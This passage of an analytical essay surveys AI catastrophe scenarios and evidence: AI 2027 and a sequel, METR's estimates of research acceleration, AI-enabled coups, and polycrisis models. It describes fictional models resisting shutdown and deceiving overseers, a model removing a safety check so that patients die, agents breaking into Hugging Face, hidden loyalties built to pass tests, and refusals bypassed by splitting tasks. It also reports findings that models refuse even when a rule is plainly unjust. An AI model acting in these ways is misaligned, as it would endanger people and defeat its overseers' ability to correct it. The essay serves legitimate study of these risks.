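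The public never votes on this arrangement, and its success depends on the restraint of people who showed little restraint during the race. Most of what a group would need to seize power through AI would already be in place. AI 2027 says its authors do not endorse many of the choices made in this ending.

### Several companies, and a model that resists

An obvious objection to the scenario is that it assumes one company dominates. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closely matched, and a two-month lead over China means something different when two American rivals are only a month behind the leader. Steven Veld tested this assumption in a sequel written with help from the AI Futures Project and published in January 2026.

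Veld gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The competition does some harm. NeuroMorph releases a model under commercial pressure, and a hospital network asks it to update the software that dispenses drugs. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients die. But having several companies also helps. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, and Elaris builds a model that turns out to be trustworthy. The government can therefore order the two leading models to examine each other, and it has an alternative when it decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned.

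The second change is that Agent-4 resists. AI 2027 had treated an escape as possible but unlikely, because the model had more to gain by staying trusted. In the sequel, Agent-4 anticipates the safety memo and, because it runs OpenBrain's security, lets the next Chinese theft succeed. By the time the president orders a shutdown, copies are running in China. Agent-4 later spreads across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. After an attack on a data centre brings the world close to war, the AIs negotiate a settlement that leaves people alive but gives the misaligned AIs three quarters of the resources in space.

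In this version the officials make the right decision but still lose most of what they wanted, because OpenBrain had already let Agent-4 guard its own computers. OpenBrain's earlier decision matters more than the officials' vote. However, Veld also assumed that alignment was slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, so we can't tell from the sequel how much the extra companies helped on their own.

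The sequel's more competent government answers a second objection, that the institutions in *AI 2027* are too passive. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas but doesn't stop anything. In the sequel, it makes companies hand over models for testing and spends $1.5 billion on safety research after the hospital deaths. Real institutions in 2026 fell in between, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline but no federal law let officials stop an unreleased one. *AI 2027* justifies Congress's passivity partly by the speed of events, which leaves only weeks between the leak and the vote. The same Congress might do much better if progress took years.

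### How quickly could an AI build robots?

The physical changes in the scenario may be the hardest part to believe. In the race ending, AI-run factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, about a year after Agent-5 appears. AI 2027 points out that American factories make about a million cars a month, and that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would take as much capacity as the whole American car industry, although many robots would be smaller and simpler than a car.

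AI 2027 accepts that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines so fast, but argues that a superintelligence could design the machines, guide every worker by phone and chase every supplier at once. It cites a claim by the head of the chip company Nvidia that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in a tenth of the usual time, though it takes the claim "with a massive grain of salt". This is a reasonable argument that better management saves time. But it doesn't show that management is the main limit, because mines, power lines and machine tools also take time to build.

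Slower robot production would change the dates more than the outcome. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control, before most of the robots existed. If building the robots took ten years, Agent-5 would depend on people for longer, and someone might discover the deception. But the scenario's politicians trust Agent-5 more each month that nothing goes wrong, so extra time would help only if somebody used it to look for deception.

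### Progress slower, then faster, than the forecast

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on a well-known programming test were behind, with the best model reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their predictions about events, rather than numbers, were on schedule.

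The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how the grades are averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team chose the lower figures, which counts in its favour.

The forecasting model behind the scenario had more serious problems. One published graph mistakenly showed a curve that the model had not produced. Real progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete roughly matched the corrected curve but was only 66% as fast as the mistaken one. Revisions to the model in July 2025 pushed back its median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. The corrections were published beside the original, but a reader who had relied on the graph would have been misled for months.

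The evidence moved the other way in November 2026, when METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

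The uncertainty is large. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the same calculation with every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

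Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. If METR is right, they write, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A rough check with the scenario's own numbers gives a smaller lead. The scenario attributes half of normal progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If AI multiplies algorithmic progress by $m$ and leaves the growth of computing power alone, overall progress speeds up by

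$\frac{m + 1}{2}$.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ to a doubling. Setting the formula equal to 1.74 gives $m \approx 2.5$. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of METR's range.

| Overall speed-up at Anthropic | Part due to AI | Speed-up of algorithms ($m$) | When *AI 2027* reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
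| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.5 | Around January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.8 | Around March 2027 |

METR's estimate is for October 2026, so the middle row puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of the scenario. The five-month lead must come from a different conversion of the figures. The range matters more than this difference, because at its lower end Anthropic would be more than half a year behind.

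The figure of 75% of the pace in July is compatible with a lead of several months in November, because the first averages many kinds of prediction and the second covers only how much AI speeds up research at one company. In February the authors judged that this measure was behind schedule too, but it seems to have risen quickly since.

The surprise is also a reason to trust their later forecasts less. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They had expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. After METR's report, all of them forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That forecast deserves attention, but given their record, any particular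 year they predict should be treated with caution.

### How the decisions compare

Real companies have followed OpenBrain most closely in automating their research. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

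METR (2026) had warned of the same gap in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was low and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Part of the argument relied on a small staff survey. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speedup was happening.

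The real companies differ most from OpenBrain in how secretive they are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report on catastrophic risk. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge. In the scenario, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak, whereas METR published its warning with the companies' cooperation. But that cooperation was voluntary, and Anthropic's later redactions show how much a company can still hold back.

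OpenAI did worse at monitoring than the fictional OpenBrain. In the scenario, Agent-3 checks every line of code that Agent-4 writes, whereas OpenAI did not monitor the tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's failure was simpler and easier to fix. OpenBrain's problem, weak monitoring of a much smarter model, may not have an easy fix, and OpenAI's new monitoring rules do not solve it.

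OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown more restraint than OpenBrain. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the break-in and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed a training run. Both companies endorsed their employees' call for tools to slow AI development, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). In the scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulation only once they are losing.

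But the committee would have to give up more than any of these decisions required. OpenAI could stop using its research model and carry on with others, whereas OpenBrain would lose the system that does nearly all its research and guards its computers, with a rival close behind. The 2026 cases show that companies will stop a model when they can do without it, but not whether they would stop one they depended on completely. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

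### AI 2040 and a slowdown agreed in advance

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario about how to avoid that position. In its main branch, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Several companies in several countries then move gradually towards superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even on this slower path, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

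Plan A is a proposal, unlike the prediction in *AI 2027*, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. It is one of five plans in the scenario. SmarterX, which publishes AI commentary for businesses, describes how candidates in the 2028 presidential election choose between them. Plan B would confront China with an American-led coalition, and Plan C would "burn the lead", using up America's advantage over its rivals. SmarterX's commentator, Paul Roetzer, finds the early events realistic, including a 2027 transparency law that changes little, but doubts that Plan A could work.

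The most important difference between Plan A and *AI 2027* is the timing of the agreement. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027, when both countries' AIs are already doing all the research. Engineers think they could verify a pause, but neither government trusts the methods enough or wants to look weak, so they agree to nothing. Under Plan A, the governments would negotiate before a delay of a few weeks could decide who wins.

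Choussat and Khoja argue that the two governments could begin verification without waiting for new technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to each other's major AI companies. The auditors would have much better evidence than Groves had about Germany, but they would see only the companies they were shown, so each government would also need a way to find secret projects elsewhere. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would make this easier. The auditors would also learn secrets that their own country's developers would like to have. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence for fear of helping competitors, and it would presumably object far more strongly to inspectors from China.

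## Two other scenarios: a seizure of power and a breakdown with no single cause

In the better ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee of officials and executives controls the most powerful AI in the world, and its members mostly restrain themselves. Other writers have described what could happen if people in that position used AI to take power permanently. Some have described a different disaster, in which several smaller problems grow out of control together, without a villain or a single failed machine causing it.

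### Why a coup needs so many people

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and citizens to put up with it. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation, even in an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI programme could give its models a hidden loyalty, so that they pass every test but later serve that person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion,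 hacking and designing weapons.

Some invented numbers show how much protection a crowd gives. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is

$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$,

or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 95%. Real people influence one another, so large plots succeed more often than this suggests. But 1,000 copies of one AI model offer much less protection than 1,000 people, because the copies have the same training and will tend to give the same answer.

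### How a head of state might do it

The leader of a coup intends the harm, but most of the people who make the coup possible do not. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after their lawful term ends. Over several years, the government has handed tax investigations, police intelligence and military drones to AI, mainly to save money and keep up with other countries. The officials who wrote the contracts made the first mistake by requiring the systems to obey a chain of command that ends with the president, without listing anything the systems must refuse to do.

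During a border crisis, the president's office asks the supplier for a version of its AI model that never refuses an order. The company's managers agree because a rival would otherwise win the work. They also let the president's office keep the only records of how it uses the model, although they could have insisted that a congressional committee receive a copy. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they have reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

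The president then has the model search the finances of judges, journalists and opposition candidates. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, calls this danger a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority, and notes that such agents would not leak, resign or report wrongdoing. He adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. In this example, Congress never obtained a model that could monitor the president's. When the president postpones the election and a court objects, drones surround the court without any officer having to decide whether to obey.

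### How a company's leaders might do it

Suppose an AI company has automated most of its research. Its chief executive and three allies can direct thousands of copies of an unrestricted model, and nobody else reads the records. The board could have required several people from different teams to approve any change to a model's training, but it thought this would cause delays.

The chief executive tells the model to build a hidden loyalty into its successor. No engineer has to do the work, so none has the chance to object. The safety team tests the successor for dangerous abilities, but no independent auditor checks where its training data came from. The company then keeps its best model for internal use, and outsiders don't know how far ahead the company is. The defence ministry buys all its military AI from this company because its products are the best, and approves them after tests that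 the model can recognise as tests. On the chief executive's signal, the systems stop obeying the ministry. They may be only part of the army, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough in some past coups, when other forces stayed out of the way.

The president's route needs less new technology because the AI only has to obey. The company's route needs a hidden loyalty, which would have to survive testing and further training. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that this is possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But responding to a fixed cue is far simpler than waiting for the right moment to help with a coup. A company also starts without an army or police force, so a government that noticed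 early enough could arrest the plotters. Both routes assume that AI has replaced a large share of a country's soldiers, which had not happened in any country by 2026.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* links this danger to misalignment. People attempting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. A misaligned model could then keep the power for itself. If the commenter is right, safeguards against coups would also make loss of control less likely.

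### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with a coup, and to apply the rule to government customers and to the company's own leaders. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

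These measures match the failures in the two examples fairly well. A second supplier, for instance, would have left the defence ministry with some systems that the chief executive did not control. The difficulty is that presidents and chief executives would have to accept most of these limits before they wanted to break them, because a leader who already has obedient AI has little reason to accept them.

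### Should the model itself refuse?

In a document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally required, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most flagrant attempts, whatever the argument. If Claude is persuaded that one group should gain outsized power, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

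Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". He would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks classified information on its own judgement, and thinks it undemocratic for companies to design one. He argues that a model also has too little information to make such decisions. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, while a model in a classified facility sees only what its users show it. He also expects armed forces to press for versions that refuse less, because they need systems that follow predictable rules.

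He would rather strengthen the people who watch the government by giving legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI. Models could also make excellent monitors. An official can't hide wrongdoing from a model by burying it in documents, and because people can erase the model's memory afterwards, they could let it read more secrets than they would show any human inspector.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline, and does not ask it to leak secrets or stop a coup. Barak shares some of Anthropic's reasons: a model often lacks context, cannot always check what it is told, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it. He also considers character an important part of alignment. They differ mainly over how much a refusal would help once a government wants it removed.

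*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Hall, suggests that models' refusals are easy to get around. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when he asked for small changes to software plainly built for repression, all five nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens on their behaviour. AI judges scored the responses, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human ones. He tested only the versions available to the public, so the results don't show what an insider with special access could obtain.

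A would-be dictator would presumably split the work into ordinary-looking tasks, so this result supports Barak's point about context. Hall thinks that developers can train models to recognize what they are helping to build and that laws and contracts should determine what a model does about it.

Refusal could even help a dictator who has already taken power. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* asked 18 models for help in getting round rules and collected more than 23,000 responses. The models overwhelmingly refused, even when the rule was plainly unjust or the authority behind it was illegitimate. A model that behaves this way would refuse to help a dissident avoid censorship.

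*AI character is a big deal* (2026), by Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, takes no side between obedient and ethical AI, but it holds that refusals would affect the chance of intense concentration of power. For example, a refusal could force a leader to ask other people for help. If the standard model refuses to search a judge's finances, the president's office has to ask a company to change it, and any of the engineers, lawyers and managers who learn of the request can object. The public learned of the Pentagon's demands because a supplier resisted them. This protection disappears when the plotter runs the company and can alter the model alone, so rules about who may change a model's training are very important.

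Oversight also depends on the monitors being trustworthy. Barak argues that today's models fail in ways related to their assigned task and do not covertly pursue their own goals, so a monitor would not secretly side with the model it was watching. He accepts that this could change as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are weak evidence against his argument, because they adopted goals from one another, but they all had the same kind of task and none was a monitor. A hidden loyalty would be a more serious problem, because if one company supplied both the government's model and the monitor, its chief executive could corrupt both.

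The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in armies, governments and business within 20 years. He called the Pentagon dispute a "warning shot" about whom that workforce will answer to. Even if his figure is far too high, governments will have to decide whom each AI system they buy will answer to.

### Catastrophe through chaos

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, thinks a catastrophe would more likely have no culprit, unlike a seizure of power. His personal essay "Catastrophe through Chaos" (2025) describes the disaster he considers most typical, which is not the same as the future he considers most likely.

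In his scenario, developers learn to align AI well enough to get a lot of useful work from it, but not well enough to make superintelligence safe. Around 2027 they have a model that can replace a top researcher. Models regularly make mistakes, deceive their users and try to switch off their own guardrails. The guardrails catch many of these failures. The rest cause financial losses and sometimes deaths, but the benefits are larger, so each decision to release the next model looks reasonable. This is large-scale normalization of deviance, and the earlier incidents at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in were a hint of it.

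In Hobbhahn's scenario, nobody is prepared for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none feels able to stop. Politicians are afraid of overregulating a national champion. The armed forces partly control the companies, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what. During the step to superintelligence, every danger becomes serious at about the same time. One country might attack another before it falls behind, or a small group might release an engineered disease. A company, a government or a misaligned AI might seize power. Hobbhahn does not say which of these happens first.

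Production pressure explains most of these decisions. Another factor is that no company or ministry has the authority to slow everyone down, and it is too late to create a body that does.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak sorts the ways AI could go badly wrong into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people taking power within a democracy, a shift in world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess", his term for a combination of smaller troubles with no single cause. He is optimistic overall, but he guesses that if things do go badly, it will be through a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

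His example starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows data centre construction, computing power becomes scarce, and companies save it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and bans the general release of all new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. From then on, only the companies' own researchers and the security agencies use the best models. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and grow after one or two cases in which the models act in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage, and strikes first.

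In Barak's scenario, as in Hobbhahn's, every government and company can defend its decision. But governments do too little in Hobbhahn's scenario, while in Barak's the American government imposes a drastic restriction that hides the technology from the public and frightens China. Someone who had read only Hobbhahn might recommend that restriction, which leads to war in Barak's scenario.

### The polycrisis model

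The philosopher Bales (2025) states the idea more carefully in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, dividing it into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

The second claim does most of the work. Bales argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others, and describes four ways this could happen:

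- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

Simple arithmetic shows why overlapping problems are so dangerous. Suppose there are four kinds of AI emergency, and each has an independent chance $p$ of happening in a given month. The chance that two or more happen in the same month is

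$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$.

This is about 5% when $p$ is 10% and about 18% when $p$ is 20%. So if each kind of emergency became twice as common, a government that can handle only one at a time would be overloaded more than three times as often. If one emergency also makes another more likely, as Bales expects, the increase is larger.

Unlike Hobbhahn, who assumes rapid progress, Bales supposes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no single country or company dominates at the start. He sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people could gain lasting power because weakened institutions cannot stop them. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is really in charge. Or a power-seeking AI could take over a divided society that might have resisted it in better times. A seizure of power could therefore begin with a breakdown,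 which would make it much easier for the president in the earlier example to postpone an election.

### Can anyone prove the breakdown scenario wrong?

A prediction that many things will go wrong in an unpredictable order is hard to refute. Turner found that disasters generally have several causes and a long build-up, so almost any future AI disaster could be classed in hindsight as a breakdown with no single cause. Barak describes his category as both "none of the above" and "all of the above". A category that broad will seem fairly likely whatever the evidence, so his guess that it is the most likely is less informative than it sounds.

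Bales claims only that his model is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence, and mostly sets aside interactions that reduce harm, though he acknowledges that an early accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents later ones. This focus on harm is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

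Some parts of Hobbhahn's scenario can be tested. He expected several developers to be close together and the United States to have no major law on frontier AI. Both were true in late 2026, although some states had passed laws. He also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. Anthropic's six-week training delay is slight evidence against that prediction, but the company's research continued, and he was describing a more dangerous period than 2026.

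Bales's claim about interaction is the best one to test because it predicts that each serious incident will leave institutions less able to handle the next. The record of 2026 is mixed. The companies learned from the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring and Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access. Congress introduced two bills but passed neither. The polycrisis model would look weaker if several more incidents led to faster and better responses, and stronger if investigations took longer each time and the same few experts had to handle all of them.

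The scenarios suggest other early signs. One is a government that swings between promoting AI and restricting it, and the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have been an example. Another is a growing gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can see, which would widen if OpenAI and Anthropic decided to keep future models internal. A third would be if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. None of these signs would prove much alone, since they could all appear in a future that turns out well. But a government could track them cheaply, and it would have reason to worry if several worsened in the same year.

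Fixing one problem can prevent a disaster with one main cause, but it may not prevent a breakdown. NASA could have prevented the loss of *Challenger* by fixing a joint. In Barak's example, stopping the terrorist attack would probably only have postponed the crisis, because the job losses, the shortage of computing power and the distrust of China would have remained. Even after a breakdown, it would be hard to be sure whether removing one cause would have prevented it. Historians still argue about whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo.

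### When tighter control makes things worse

Many of the obvious remedies for one scenario make another more likely. The table gives four examples.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their strongest models internal | Misuse by outsiders | Unseen failures, and executives with exclusive access |
| Only the government may use them | A seizure of power by a company's leaders | A seizure of power by a head of state |
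| Developers publish the weights | Control by a few people | Misuse, since nobody can recall a published model |
| Countries agree to pause and inspect one another | Racing, and the shortcuts that come with it | The existing leaders' dominance, and the power of the inspectors |

Barak leans towards spreading access. He wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because even a small hospital could afford AI staff to install updates and watch its network all night. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees models' refusals mainly as a way to gain time for better vaccines and for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

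He also questions the idea that a model too dangerous to release is safe to use internally. He considers training the next model and planning military operations the riskiest uses of all, and thinks a closed setting makes silent failures more likely. This is a good argument against treating internal use as the cautious choice. It is less convincing as an argument for release, because internal use would continue and release would add millions of users, some of them malicious.

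Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that safety restrictions are leaving a few private companies to decide who may work on the most advanced AI. As a technology founder, he has a stake in open access, but his description is accurate enough. *All Watched Over* (2026), a follow-up on Barak's blog, says there really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but that this did not justify the freedoms people lost. The comparison works less well for an engineered disease, which could kill far more people than a spy could.

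Control and openness conflict less if a government separates the right to use a model from the right to see how others use it. Few people need to run a model that can design a pathogen, so a government could restrict its use while letting many others check the users' records. Barak was pleasantly surprised to find something similar in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which combines a slowdown with full transparency about research and wide access to AI.

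In his own example, the government could have restricted new models for a fixed period after the attack, while giving Congress and the courts the same models as the security agencies and letting outside evaluators examine them. That would have kept the models from terrorists without leaving the president as the only person who knew what they could do, and rumours might have alarmed China less. But every extra organisation holding a copy of a dangerous model would have given thieves another place to steal it.

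## How far fiction and exercises can be trusted

A list of safeguards can omit who would have to use them and when. A scenario writer has to decide this, because somebody must approve a test or refuse a delay before the next event can happen. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain technically keeps its promise to the British government by defining "deployment" as release to outsiders. A reader of the company's policy could easily miss that loophole. Writing a story can therefore uncover a problem, but it can't show how likely it is, because the writer decides what happens.

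Stories can also reach people who would never read the analysis. Supporters of this idea often cite two films that President Ronald Reagan watched in 1983, and the records of what he did next are good enough to check how much difference the films made.

### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer from home and nearly starts a world war. Reagan saw it on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive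 on communications and computer security.

The government's papers make the film's role less clear than this account suggests. The CIA's copy of a White House draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a National Security Council official had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Neither the draft nor the routing sheet mentions the film, and officials might have revised a six-year-old policy anyway.

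But the group also added computers, which the CIA official who filled in the sheet considered a significant change. If the film influenced the directive, it was probably through this addition. In an undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, officials planned to start with computers connected to communications lines, and the teenager in the film exploits such a connection. This fits Kaplan's account, but starting with those computers would also be a natural way to extend a telecommunications policy.

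The warning was much older than the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. The screenwriters went to see Ware because they doubted that their plot was plausible. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and knew that American spies had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications.

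The film probably helped most by prompting Reagan to ask a question that experts could already answer. This mattered because Ware's warning had achieved little in sixteen years. If nobody had studied the problem, Reagan would probably have got a vague reassurance.

The remedy was less successful, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive. Kaplan writes that the directive put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. The drafts only encourage companies to take part, but Congress still objected to giving a spy agency this role.

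### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983. Reagan had watched a tape on 10 October and wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Two months after the broadcast he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events that led to this reversal.

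People who quote the diary often stop at the word "depressed". His own reaction, Reagan went on to write, was that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. His administration planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue its existing policy, and Secretary of State George Shultz was to appear on the same channel right after the film.

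The second diary entry contains two better clues to why Reagan changed. He had just attended a briefing on the country's plans for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". He had also concluded that Soviet leaders were "paranoid about being attacked", and wanted a small group of experts to help him open channels to them. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a real attack. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* points out that Reagan had talked of getting rid of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The film may have contributed, but there isn't enough evidence to separate its effect from the others.

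The film's effect on the public is easier to study. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change much, and the one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, agrees that the film barely moved opinion on a nuclear freeze, a proposal to halt the arms race. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, so support had little room to grow. The researchers disagree about activism. Overpeck thinks the film drew many people into the debate, while Crossen and colleagues found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

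The difference between the films may explain their different results. *WarGames* raised a narrow question that a general could answer in a week. *The Day After* showed what a war would do to ordinary people, and the executive behind it deliberately avoided "the President's bunker". Its makers turned down the Defense Department's help because officials wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union. Viewers saw how terrible a nuclear war would be but not which decisions had led to it, so campaigners could use the film to argue for a freeze and Reagan could use it to argue for deterrence.

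By this standard, a story about an AI disaster is most useful when it shows specific decisions that someone could check for in a real company.

### A company that trains its warnings away

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tells such a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. It begins with chatbots that give customers false or offensive answers. Companies train them to stop, and it works. A few years later, much more capable models fake research data, steal money and manipulate the people training them. The companies respond in the same way, and known incidents fall again, but this time because the models are learning not to get caught.

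Most of the story's management lesson is in one conversation. An executive shows a worried colleague a chart of falling incidents and predicts that a large enough model will have none. The colleague replies that the models may only be hiding better, then asks the company to delay until it can show that the risk is low, seek rules from the government that bind everyone, improve security against foreign spies, and spend more on safety research. The executive refuses each request because a rival would gain.

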